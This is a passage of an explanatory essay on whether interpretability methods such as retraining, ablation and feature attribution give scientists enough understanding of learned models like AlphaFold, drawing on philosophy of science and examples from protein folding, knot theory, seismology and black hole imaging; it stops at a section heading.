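# Is current interpretability good enough for the scientific use of machine learning models, and what would count as insufficient?

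## What do scientists ask of a learned model, and what is interpretability?

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein can do in a cell. For more than fifty years biologists tried to work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered a neural network, AlphaFold 2, in CASP14, a blind contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million predicted structures.

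*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold does not derive a protein's structure from any compact symbolic theory. RNA folding shows what such a theory can look like. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) explains that RNA bases pair up by simple rules, the pairs form helices and loops, and these then arrange themselves in space. Because the energy of pairing dominates, a person can work out the structure in stages. In proteins the stages depend on each other too strongly for that, and almost seven decades of work have produced no equivalent rules. The paper describes AlphaFold as a "complex black box of pattern recognition" that casts little light on how folding happens.

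Scientists in many other fields now work with models like this. *Interpretability* means both the methods for finding out how a trained model produces its outputs and the understanding those methods give. Whether today's methods are good enough depends heavily on what a scientist wants to claim with the model's help.

### What a trained model is

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "model" to mean a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. Training sets the parameters $\theta$, which are numbers. A computer runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. People choose the general form of the function and the training examples,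 but not the final parameter values.

A very small network shows what reading those numbers can involve. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and compute

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2,\ 0), \quad h_2 = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\ 0), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has nine parameters, and a person can see from them that it counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two. Even in a network this simple, the parameters don't determine what the inputs represent. The inputs could stand for the truth of two sentences or the positions of two switches, and people have to supply that interpretation.

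AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters, and researchers can access them. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, altered them at will on two laptop graphics cards. But nobody can follow a calculation with 93 million parameters the way anyone can follow one with nine. *Opacity* means that people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters.

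Opacity comes in degrees, and AlphaFold 2's designers knew a lot about what they were building. They gave the network alignments of related proteins, because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together over evolution. They arranged its updates in triangles, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent. Training produced the part they did not write, which connects particular patterns in those alignments to particular protein shapes.

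Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine learning models differ from classical scientific models only in size. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that they differ in kind. In his view, the elements of a computer simulation can represent elements of the simulated system, however crudely, while a learned model at first represents only the overall connection between inputs and outputs. Both views allow that someone may later discover what the parts of a network correspond to.

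### Opacity about how, and opacity about what

Boge, a philosopher of science, divides a network's opacity into two dimensions. One concerns *how* the network learns, that is, how training changes the function it computes and what happens in its layers during training. The other concerns *what* the network has learned, meaning the features of the data that drive its success.

Researchers can reduce either kind of opacity without reducing the other. Someone might track how information moves through a network's layers as it trains on arbitrary dots, and learn something about networks in general but nothing about proteins. Someone else might remove one physical quantity from the data and check whether the predictions get much worse, without examining the inside of the network. Boge argues that opacity about what was learned is what sets deep learning apart. Simulations can also be too complex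 to follow, but a simulation starts from somebody's idea of the target, so its programmers know what they put in.

The distinction matters for claims that developers now make. Biohub (2026) is the research organisation that released the newer structure predictor ESMFold2 in May. Its core hypothesis is that training a language model on sequences from all of life will cause it to internalise the rules by which proteins fold and interact. This is a claim about what the model has learned, so an engineer could know every detail of the training run and still be unable to check it.

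### Understanding a model, and understanding with it

"Understanding AlphaFold" can mean knowing how the network gets its answers or, more loosely, understanding proteins better because the network exists. Boge treats explaining the model as a proximate aim and argues that the ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomenon. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treats understanding AI separately from AI's contribution to understanding. Beisbart allows that AlphaFold 2 can perhaps provide an understanding of protein folding, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict of Bustamante and colleagues.

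Scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model without understanding the model, or the reverse. Experimentalists learn about real proteins by using AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret electron microscope images, and they don't need to know how the network works internally. Now suppose a complete account of the network showed that it infers which amino acids touch from their shared mutations, then fits a shape to those contacts. That account would fully explain the model, but it wouldn't explain how a real protein chain folds into its final shape.

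Boge describes three ways scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon. They can explain the model and learn a new way to approach the subject from it. They can build a different, explanatory model that matches the original model's predictions. Or they can study the predictions directly without explaining the model, though Boge expects this to give a weaker kind of understanding.

A model's *reliability* is how well its predictions match what happens in the world, within a stated range of conditions. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how well it matches what the model computes, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about the world.

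The literature has no settled vocabulary. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for the further step of connecting that structure to existing knowledge in a field. They note that physicists often use the two words interchangeably.

### Three kinds of claim

A *predictive claim* states that a model's outputs can be relied on under stated conditions. For AlphaFold 2, one such claim might be that when the network's own confidence score is high, the predicted backbone will be close to the one an experiment would find. Jumper and colleagues compared that score with actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains released after the training data cut-off, and found a correlation of 0.76. The claim has to include its conditions because accuracy drops substantially when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the network does much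 worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with chains of a different kind.

A *candidate hypothesis* is a claim about how a phenomenon might work, put forward for testing. Philosophers call it a "how-possibly" claim. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* gives a good example. Biologists knew that a sperm protein, IZUMO1, binds an egg protein, JUNO, and that this makes the two cells stick together, but it was unclear what the pair does in the fusion itself. The researchers used AlphaFold to search for predicted contacts among proteins that matter in fertilisation, and found a predicted complex of five, three from the sperm and two from the egg. The complex fits the way the proteins sit on the two facing membranes. The researchers proposed that these five proteins could assemble where the cells fuse. Such complexes are short-lived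 and hard to detect in the laboratory, so a specific suggestion about what to look for is useful even if it turns out to be wrong.

A *mechanistic claim* is about how a phenomenon actually works, including what would happen under intervention (philosophers say "how-actually"). Bustamante and colleagues discuss one example, the claim that the protein cytochrome c folds in a fixed order, one unit of a few tens of amino acids at a time. The evidence comes from proteins loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. As the chain folds, exposed stretches swap their deuterium for ordinary hydrogen, while stretches that have already folded keep theirs. Cytochrome c went through the same intermediate shapes in the same order every time, and experiments on ribonuclease H also suggested a fixed order. If later units need the earlier ones in place, disrupting an early unit should hold up the rest.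 Joining the two ends of the chain and cutting it open somewhere else should do little harm to folding if the units stay intact, and many proteins do reach their usual shape afterwards.

Not everyone accepts that proteins generally fold in a fixed order. In the rival "funnel" model, proteins reach the same shape by many routes, and Bustamante and colleagues call the controversy unresolved. An accurate structure from AlphaFold 2 cannot settle it. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) explains that structure prediction gives the endpoint of folding but not the pathway or its speed. A scientist can therefore have a very well-supported predictive claim about cytochrome c without having a mechanistic one.

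### The methods

*Retraining* means training a model again with one thing changed (the random seed, the data, the input features or the architecture) and comparing the results. For example, some proteins take more than one shape, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes how Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's architecture on data that excluded the alternative shapes. The resulting model, CFold, still predicted 57% of the alternative shapes correctly.

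*Hypothesis testing* takes rival accounts of what a model has learned and looks for cases where they predict different behaviour. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test how AlphaFold 2 can sometimes predict both shapes of proteins that switch between very different folds. CFold, a version that never saw the second shape in training, should also predict it if AlphaFold 2 relies on general principles of folding, but should fail if AlphaFold 2 memorised it.

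*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a model or its input and measuring what changes. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without one of their large sequence databases, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 0.7 points without a different database and by 6.1 points without both, so each had looked nearly dispensable only because the other was there.

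*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. It is a common form of *post-hoc explanation*, a description of a trained model's behaviour produced after training. The widely used method SHAP borrows its scoring rule from game theory: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves at each step, and average over every possible order. In symbols, with $n$ features in a set $N$ and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ scores

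$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

For the input (1, 0), the nine-parameter network outputs 1. If an unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 0.5 when neither input is known, 0.5 when only one is known, and 1 when both are known. The input revealed second therefore accounts for the whole increase of 0.5, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input a score of 0.25. A network with the opposite rule, which outputs 1 when its inputs match, would give the same two scores for the input (1, 1), so the scores assign credit to each input without identifying the rule.

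A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a quantity from another model's internal activity. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) probed ESMFold, a protein structure predictor that keeps one set of numbers for each amino acid and another for each pair. In the deeper layers, they could easily read the distance between two amino acids from the pair numbers, but barely from the numbers for individual amino acids. Jumper and colleagues similarly froze AlphaFold 2 and trained a separate read-out for each of its 48 main blocks, which showed the predicted structure improving from block to block.

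A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will mean one recognisable thing. For ESMFold's activity on single amino acids, Liu and colleagues used dictionaries of 8,192 entries, with at most 16 active at a time, and recovered 86% to 90% of the variation. A language model then named the entries. As Liu and colleagues point out, a tidy dictionary does not by itself show that the model uses its entries.

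*Circuit analysis* is meant to close that gap by tracing which internal features influence which others. Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature in an earlier block contributes to each feature in a later one, then checked the links by intervening in the running model.

*Symbolic regression* fits a formula to a model's outputs. A program searches combinations of variables and operations for a short expression that closely matches those outputs. If it finds one, the scientist can reason with it on paper. Boge cautions that the physicists who use this method have worked on well-understood benchmark data, and that it might be significantly harder on data nobody understands yet.

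### The question in dispute

The *sufficiency claim* is that retraining, hypothesis testing and ablation give scientists enough understanding of a learned model. Its opponents also want an account of the mechanism or the causes, and some add that even a full account of a model may not explain the phenomenon being modeled.

Few philosophers have defended exactly those three methods, but several have defended something close. According to Boge, Durán and Formanek hold that extensive testing and robustness checks can justify trust in a model's outputs without anyone inspecting its internals. Sullivan argues that the understanding a model provides is limited by missing evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, not by the model's complexity, and that scientists can gather such evidence while the model stays opaque. A more modest defence is limited to discovery, where a model only has to suggest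 ideas that other evidence will later justify.

Others think this concedes too much. Duede argues that scientists may need to know whether a model obeys certain principles before they can judge its reliability at all. Scorzato argues that lower interpretability makes any assessment of reliability less plausible. Räz and Beisbart accept Sullivan's thesis only for a loose grasp of a subject, which doesn't include knowing why something happens. Boge mostly agrees with them and regards explaining the model as almost necessary for understanding the phenomenon.

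Working scientists also disagree, often depending on the task. Gambhir and colleagues accept a black box that only speeds up a calculation physicists already trust, provided they validate it in different regimes, but say a genuine discovery must be both highly interpretable and highly explainable. Among protein scientists, Griffié and colleagues worry that the success of structure prediction may narrow the field's attention to the final shape while the mechanism of folding is still not fully understood.

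## Why might retraining, hypothesis testing and ablation be enough?

The sufficiency claim is easiest to judge as an argument with numbered steps:

1. Scientists can copy a trained model, alter it and rerun it as often as they like.
2. Experiments of this kind, in which someone changes one thing and sees what else changes, are how science learns about other complex systems.
3. A scientific claim needs evidence, and that evidence need not come from reading the mechanism inside the model.
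4. So retraining, hypothesis testing and ablation can give scientists enough understanding of a learned model for the claims they make with it.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares networks with brains and points out that researchers have all the information about a trained network and can run any experiment on it. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this access to the brain. But experiments on a model don't give researchers better access to the proteins or earthquakes it represents.

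Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expresses something like the second premise in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He says that responsible use of AI in science includes using "the scientific method itself" to understand AI's limitations, capabilities and risks. He doesn't name the three methods or suggest that they would be enough. Building theories of mechanisms is also part of the scientific method, so someone who thinks the three methods aren't enough could agree with his whole remark.

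The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is also its least rigorous step. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how, so some claims clearly don't need a mechanism, but that doesn't show that no claim needs one. The philosophers who come closest to defending the sufficiency claim consider different claims, and some of their arguments apply more widely than others.

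### When the model only suggests an idea

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) asks why scientists keep making discoveries with opaque networks when philosophers keep warning that opacity makes good science difficult. Duede's explanation uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are right. As long as a network's output stays in the context of discovery, its opacity doesn't affect whether the eventual finding is justified.

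One of Duede's cases comes from knot theory. To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected to their algebraic ones, but the suspicion was too vague to prove. A team trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature $\sigma$, from a list of geometric quantities. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, and the network was right about 78% of the time, so there was probably something to find. The team then measured how sensitive the network's error $L$ was to each geometric quantity $x_i$, averaged over the set $X$ of training examples:

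$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Three quantities stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a new one, the slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They built awkward knots that broke the guess, and repaired it. The result is a theorem: there is a constant $c$ such that every knot $K$ in the broad class of hyperbolic knots satisfies

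$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3},$$

where vol and inj are two more geometric quantities, the volume and the injectivity radius. The proof doesn't depend on the network at all. If the network had been wrong about most knots, the theorem would be just as true.

Duede considers the objection that the sensitivity scores look like interpretability. Duede replies that the scores only concern the inputs, which people could read anyway, and that the team could have searched through combinations of inputs to see which predicted best. In practice, that search would mean retraining with different input features, so retraining could have replaced the feature attribution.

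Duede's other case, about earthquakes, has no interpretive step. The best existing theory of where aftershocks happen had an AUC of 0.583. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random place that had an aftershock above a random place that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A neural network reached 0.85. The researchers compared maps of the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities, and found three quantities that account for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Geophysicists can judge a theory that uses these quantities by their usual standards, without asking whether the network represents the quantities.

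Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, doubts that discovery and justification are so separate. Scientists decide which suggestions to pursue partly by judging how reliable the source is. In Rathkopf's account, AlphaFold won funding before anyone had validated it on a large scale, because its developers had theoretical reasons to expect plausible structures.

How much this matters depends on what a test costs. A proof settles the knot conjecture wherever the idea came from. But a laboratory that can afford to test five predicted protein complexes out of thousands relies on the model to choose the five, and it may never learn what it missed. Duede can accept most of this, having said that a good record on unseen data is enough to guide pursuit. (Rathkopf also reads Duede as holding that AI is fundamentally a tool for discovery, which is broader than what the 2022 paper argues.)

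Duede's concession limits the argument more than Rathkopf's objection does. Duede thinks opacity gets in the way of evaluating a model's output when scientists treat that output itself as the finding, as in protein structure prediction. The argument therefore doesn't support a biologist who looks up an AlphaFold structure and reports it as the protein's shape.

### When the output is the finding

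Reliabilists try to help that biologist by arguing that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies this to algorithms, stating that a person is justified in accepting an algorithm's output as adequate for a task if and only if the algorithm is reliable for that task. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops this view, which he calls *computational reliabilism*. He also argues that looking inside the algorithm wouldn't justify its outputs, because defending an answer by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular.

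For Durán, an algorithm is reliable if it would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which is a stronger condition than having usually given them so far. The evidence comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as error rates and validation against clinical data. Others concern how well the algorithm fits the concepts and theories of its field, or whether other researchers have replicated and debated its results. Retraining and hypothesis testing fit easily among these indicators, but Durán doesn't think any single set of them guarantees reliability.

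Durán's main example is a good warning against relying on retraining alone. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. They worried that the network had fitted noise, so they retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Accuracy fell to 48%, as expected if the original labels carried real information. Accuracy held when they retrained the network with a modified architecture. They then announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

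Durán thinks Wu and Zhang's belief was still unjustified, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network's two categories leave out. Both retraining checks tested whether there was a pattern in the photographs, but not whether it had anything to do with crime. Someone who thinks these methods are enough can answer that Wu and Zhang needed a better hypothesis test, perhaps on photographs from a more varied set of people. That's fair, but somebody has to think of the test, and the idea would come from knowing about crime and photography.

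Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds to another objection. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that an algorithm can make an error too rare to change its success rate but bad enough that people should stop trusting it. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds into a flight because its guidance software converted a velocity to a 16-bit integer too small to hold it. The same software had worked on Ariane 4 and in testing. Durán replies that such errors happen when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In this case, nobody had formally verified the old module for the new rocket's flight path. Durán proposes setting conditions under which people suspend or revise their trust.

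This works well for Ariane 5, where investigators could read the code, find the faulty conversion and name the missing check. They often can't do this with a learned network. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado, whose argument Rathkopf discusses, argues that rigorous use of a model requires knowing how and why it fails. He concludes that either reliabilists include that knowledge among their indicators, and so have to deal with opacity, or their assessments of reliability aren't good enough for rigorous science.

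Rathkopf's solution is to assess the whole workflow around the model. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, sometimes wrongly predicts a neat, compact structure for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced this problem by changing the training data but couldn't eliminate it. They knew that shapeless stretches tend to be loose and exposed to their surroundings, so the system generates many candidate structures, and a ranking step favours exposed ones and penalises overlapping atoms. Another part of the network, trained to predict errors, gives each region a confidence score. The developers checked on proteins outside the training data that low scores identify the shapeless stretches. None of these steps requires tracing an error back to a parameter.

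Rathkopf's second example is weather forecasting, where the safeguard is different. A model called SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically for a total of 512. Any generated forecast could combine a temperature and a pressure that can't physically occur together, and the developers admit they can't rule this out. But each forecast has little weight in the total, and the developers tested the resulting probabilities against past weather data they had held back from training. Their predictive claim is about the probabilities, so a few impossible forecasts do little to undermine it.

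Rathkopf acknowledges that both workflows depend on mature knowledge of the thing being predicted, and that scientists who lack it may be unable to build a reliable workflow at all. This is a problem for the claim that these methods are enough everywhere, because scientists often most want help with the subjects they know least about.

### Opaque algorithms and black holes

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) test the reliabilist idea in a field where direct checks are impossible. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world, but its data are so sparse that many very different images fit them. The collaboration therefore ran several imaging methods and trusted what they agreed on. A ring kept appearing, but the bright spots on it moved from method to method, so the collaboration treated the spots as artefacts.

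None of those methods used machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions under which an opaque learned method could join them. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of biases their choices introduce. They should test the method on cases that other methods have already explored. If they go beyond those cases, the results should agree with those of independent methods.

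A model's opacity can matter little when experts can check each of its outputs, as they did in a search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which were used to train a classifier. The classifier then flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and scientists looked through the images and confirmed 1,701.

PRIMO, a learned imaging method, made the picture of the black hole M87* about twice as sharp. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from physics simulations so that it could infer fine detail from coarse structure. The extra detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so there is no independent way to check it. PRIMO also relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the same observations. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should rely on the extra detail. Making PRIMO more transparent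 wouldn't fix the problem, because it doesn't use a deep network and is already less opaque than methods that do.

So far this favours the sufficiency claim, and Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to insist on interpretable algorithms when the conditions hold. Their other case counts against the claim. Physicists use hand-written programs to simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The collaboration compared these simulations with eleven observed properties, and no single model matched them all. When the team changed the assumptions, only six of the altered models passed at first, and those failed when run for longer. The team doesn't know whether the models lack some physics, one of the measurements is wrong, or the fault is numerical.

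Doboszewski and Elder say that this black box does need opening. The simulations meet the first premise as well as any network does, since physicists can change and rerun them, but physicists still haven't located the fault through these experiments. An imaging algorithm only has to produce the right picture, which other methods can check, but the simulations are supposed to describe what the gas is doing.

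### Evidence that connects the model to the world

A reliable model doesn't necessarily help scientists understand the phenomenon it models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its phenomenon *link uncertainty*, and argues from examples that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only two kinds of coin and a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the moves continue until every coin stays put. The board ends up segregated. Few models are more transparent, but at first this one only showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences without institutional racism. Researchers tested whether such preferences influence where people actually move only many years later, and even then the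 evidence was limited.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from pictures of skin. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking the look of a mole to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- The "deep patient" model predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on one form of diabetes. Its developers suspected that routine screening was to blame, which suggests the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
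- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures per person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photos.

Sullivan thinks the first network can give real understanding but the third can't, at least not of the causes of sexual orientation. The two networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference.

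The comparison shows that opacity isn't decisive by itself, but opacity could still be a problem. Researchers knew what to test about Schelling's model because they could read its rule. With the deep patient model, someone has to work out which patterns it uses before a clinic can investigate whether those patterns cause disease. In the melanoma case, much of the understanding was already in dermatology textbooks, and it's debatable how much the network added.

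Sullivan also concedes that modellers need some high-level knowledge of what a network is doing. Without it, they could end up with a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan thinks saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, can provide enough of this knowledge. That may be right, but a saliency map is a feature attribution, which is a kind of post-hoc explanation. Sullivan's position therefore includes some post-hoc explanation as well as outside evidence, and isn't a defence of the three methods alone.

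### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording recommend that if a trained network is too complicated to describe, scientists try to understand how people made it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture, an objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and a learning rule, and students learn to understand all three in an ordinary course. Nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels they understand the millions of parameters that training produces.

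Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that some skills can't be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to write similar rules for Go, but their books still leave out most of what a strong player knows. Researchers have also tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they couldn't easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks still weren't readable. Lillicrap and Kording think such networks are hard to compress because what they learn comes from a complicated world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short principle would let anyone derive such facts.

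This gives some support to retraining, since a researcher can change the architecture, objective and learning rule between runs. It gives less support to ablation. Lillicrap and Kording list removing units among several techniques that, in their view, had not produced a good understanding of well-known networks such as AlphaGo. They were judging the field as it stood in 2019, but they accept the first premise completely.

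A more basic difficulty is that the part of a scientific model that won't compress came from the world, which is what scientists want to know about. Knowing AlphaFold's training recipe reduces what Boge calls opacity about how the network learns, but leaves open what it learned about proteins. Sullivan's examples show how wide that gap can be, because roughly the same method produced both the melanoma network and the sexual orientation network.

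Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of a short description of a trained network. They expect good models in simple domains, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, and they allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing networks. Nobody knows yet whether protein folding is more like the reflex or the balloons.

### Accurate models and understanding in neuroscience

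Some philosophers think that the better a model predicts, the less it helps people understand. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues this about models of the brain. An older method for estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex is simple and easy to grasp, but its assumptions are inaccurate. A newer neural network predicts the movements more accurately but is opaque. Chirimuuta argues that writing out the network's equations wouldn't help much, because there would be too many terms and they would be nonlinear.

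Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that such models must therefore tell us less about the brain. In their view, someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict roughly what it will do without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to intervene on it. A model that is hard to understand could help with all of this more than an easy one, if people do the work of interpreting it.

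This seems right, and it removes a reason for avoiding opaque models. But the argument depends on interpretation. Crook and Kästner expect understanding to come from combining traditional neuroscience with neural networks and systematic post-hoc interpretability, provided that interpreting the model is feasible. Chirimuuta's doubt is largely about whether people could grasp what such work uncovers. So Crook and Kästner give scientists reason to use complex models and to keep trying to interpret them.

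### Which claims the arguments cover

Duede's argument applies to candidate hypotheses, and it is strongest where an independent test, such as a proof, is easy and conclusive. Durán's reliabilism applies to predictive claims within the conditions that people have tested. Rathkopf's workflows and the four conditions for black hole imaging strengthen that case, and agreement between independent methods can extend it somewhat to conditions that haven't been tested.

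Sullivan's argument also covers candidate hypotheses. It supports mechanistic claims only when outside evidence has established the link, and then that evidence provides much of the support. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about understanding how networks come to be, so it doesn't directly support any of the three kinds of claim about a phenomenon. Crook and Kästner allow for mechanistic claims, provided someone manages to interpret the model. None of these arguments shows that retraining, hypothesis testing and ablation of the model alone can support a mechanistic claim about the world.

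## What does retraining a model show?

Retraining produces a new model, so a scientist learns about the data, architecture and training procedure rather than about the model they already have. Changing the random seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Withholding some data shows what a model can learn without it, and removing a feature shows whether the remaining features can substitute for it. Switching to a different class of model, such as decision trees in place of a linear formula, shows whether a conclusion depends on the kind of function being fitted.

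### A new random seed

Training involves chance. The computer starts from random parameter values, shuffles the examples and, in many networks, switches off randomly chosen units at each step (dropout). A number called the seed fixes all these choices. If five runs that differ only in their seed vary by two points of accuracy, a one-point drop after some other change is little evidence that the change had an effect.

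The random seed sometimes has a large effect on training. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (*OpenFold*, 2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 along with its training code, which DeepMind had not released. They trained it five times with the original rule for capping large errors. Two runs learned quickly, two learned late and one never caught up. After they changed how the cap worked, all 15 runs learned quickly. A group that trained the model only once under the old rule might have concluded that the design didn't work.

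### One feature removed

Statisticians call the cost of doing without a feature its leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for an input feature). It is the error of a model retrained without feature $j$, minus the error of the full model. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) writes this as an average over $n$ test cases:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\hat m_{-j}(x_i^{-j}),\,y_i\bigr)-\ell\bigl(\hat m(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

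Here $\hat m$ is the full model, $\hat m_{-j}$ is the retrained one, $x_i^{-j}$ is test case $i$ with feature $j$ left out, and $\ell$ measures the error of a single prediction.

Suppose $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With plenty of data, a linear model learns to use $x_1$ as its prediction of $y$ and ignore $x_2$, and its average squared error is $\sigma^2$.

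Now set $x_1$ to its mean in the trained model. The model predicts 0 every time, so its error becomes the whole variance of $y$, which is $1+\sigma^2$. The error has risen by 1.00. If someone instead retrains the model without $x_1$, it learns to predict $0.9x_2$, and its error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1+\varepsilon-0.9x_2)^2\bigr] = 1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 + \sigma^2 = 0.19+\sigma^2.$$

This time the error has risen by only 0.19.

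Both numbers are right. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are temperatures at two nearby weather stations. If the first thermometer breaks while the model is in use, and someone fills in the average temperature, the error rises by 1.00, because this model relies entirely on the first station. If nobody had ever built the first station, the error of a model trained on the second would have been only 0.19 higher. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) makes the same distinction between a variable's importance to a given model and its importance to the prediction task. The paper doesn't argue for one over the other, which seems right, since a scientist could reasonably want to know either.

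The 0.19 is a misleading measure of how heavily the trained model relies on $x_1$, because it also depends on how well the other features predict $x_1$. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that in a linear model LOCO equals the feature's squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the example, that is $1^2 \times (1-0.9^2) = 0.19$. With a perfect correlation, LOCO would be zero however heavily the model relied on $x_1$. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends removing related features as a group. Removing both stations raises the error by 1.00, but the scientist has to know which features to group.

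Shapley values, the scoring rule behind SHAP, don't solve this either. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a version that averages the benefit of adding a feature across models trained on every subset of the features. In the weather example, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0.595 and $x_2$ 0.405, although $y$ doesn't depend on $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known.

Retraining is easy to misread, but disturbing the trained model without retraining it can also mislead. The 1.00 is trustworthy here because the model is linear. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use nearly the same example with a more flexible model, a random forest. They find that shuffling one feature creates combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that hardly ever occur in training, where the forest's predictions are poor. Retraining without the feature is one of the remedies they recommend.

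Both numbers depend only on how the three quantities vary together, so neither shows what causes $y$. If $y$ caused $x_1$ and the correlations were the same, a scientist would still get 1.00 and 0.19.

### Using retraining to grade attribution methods

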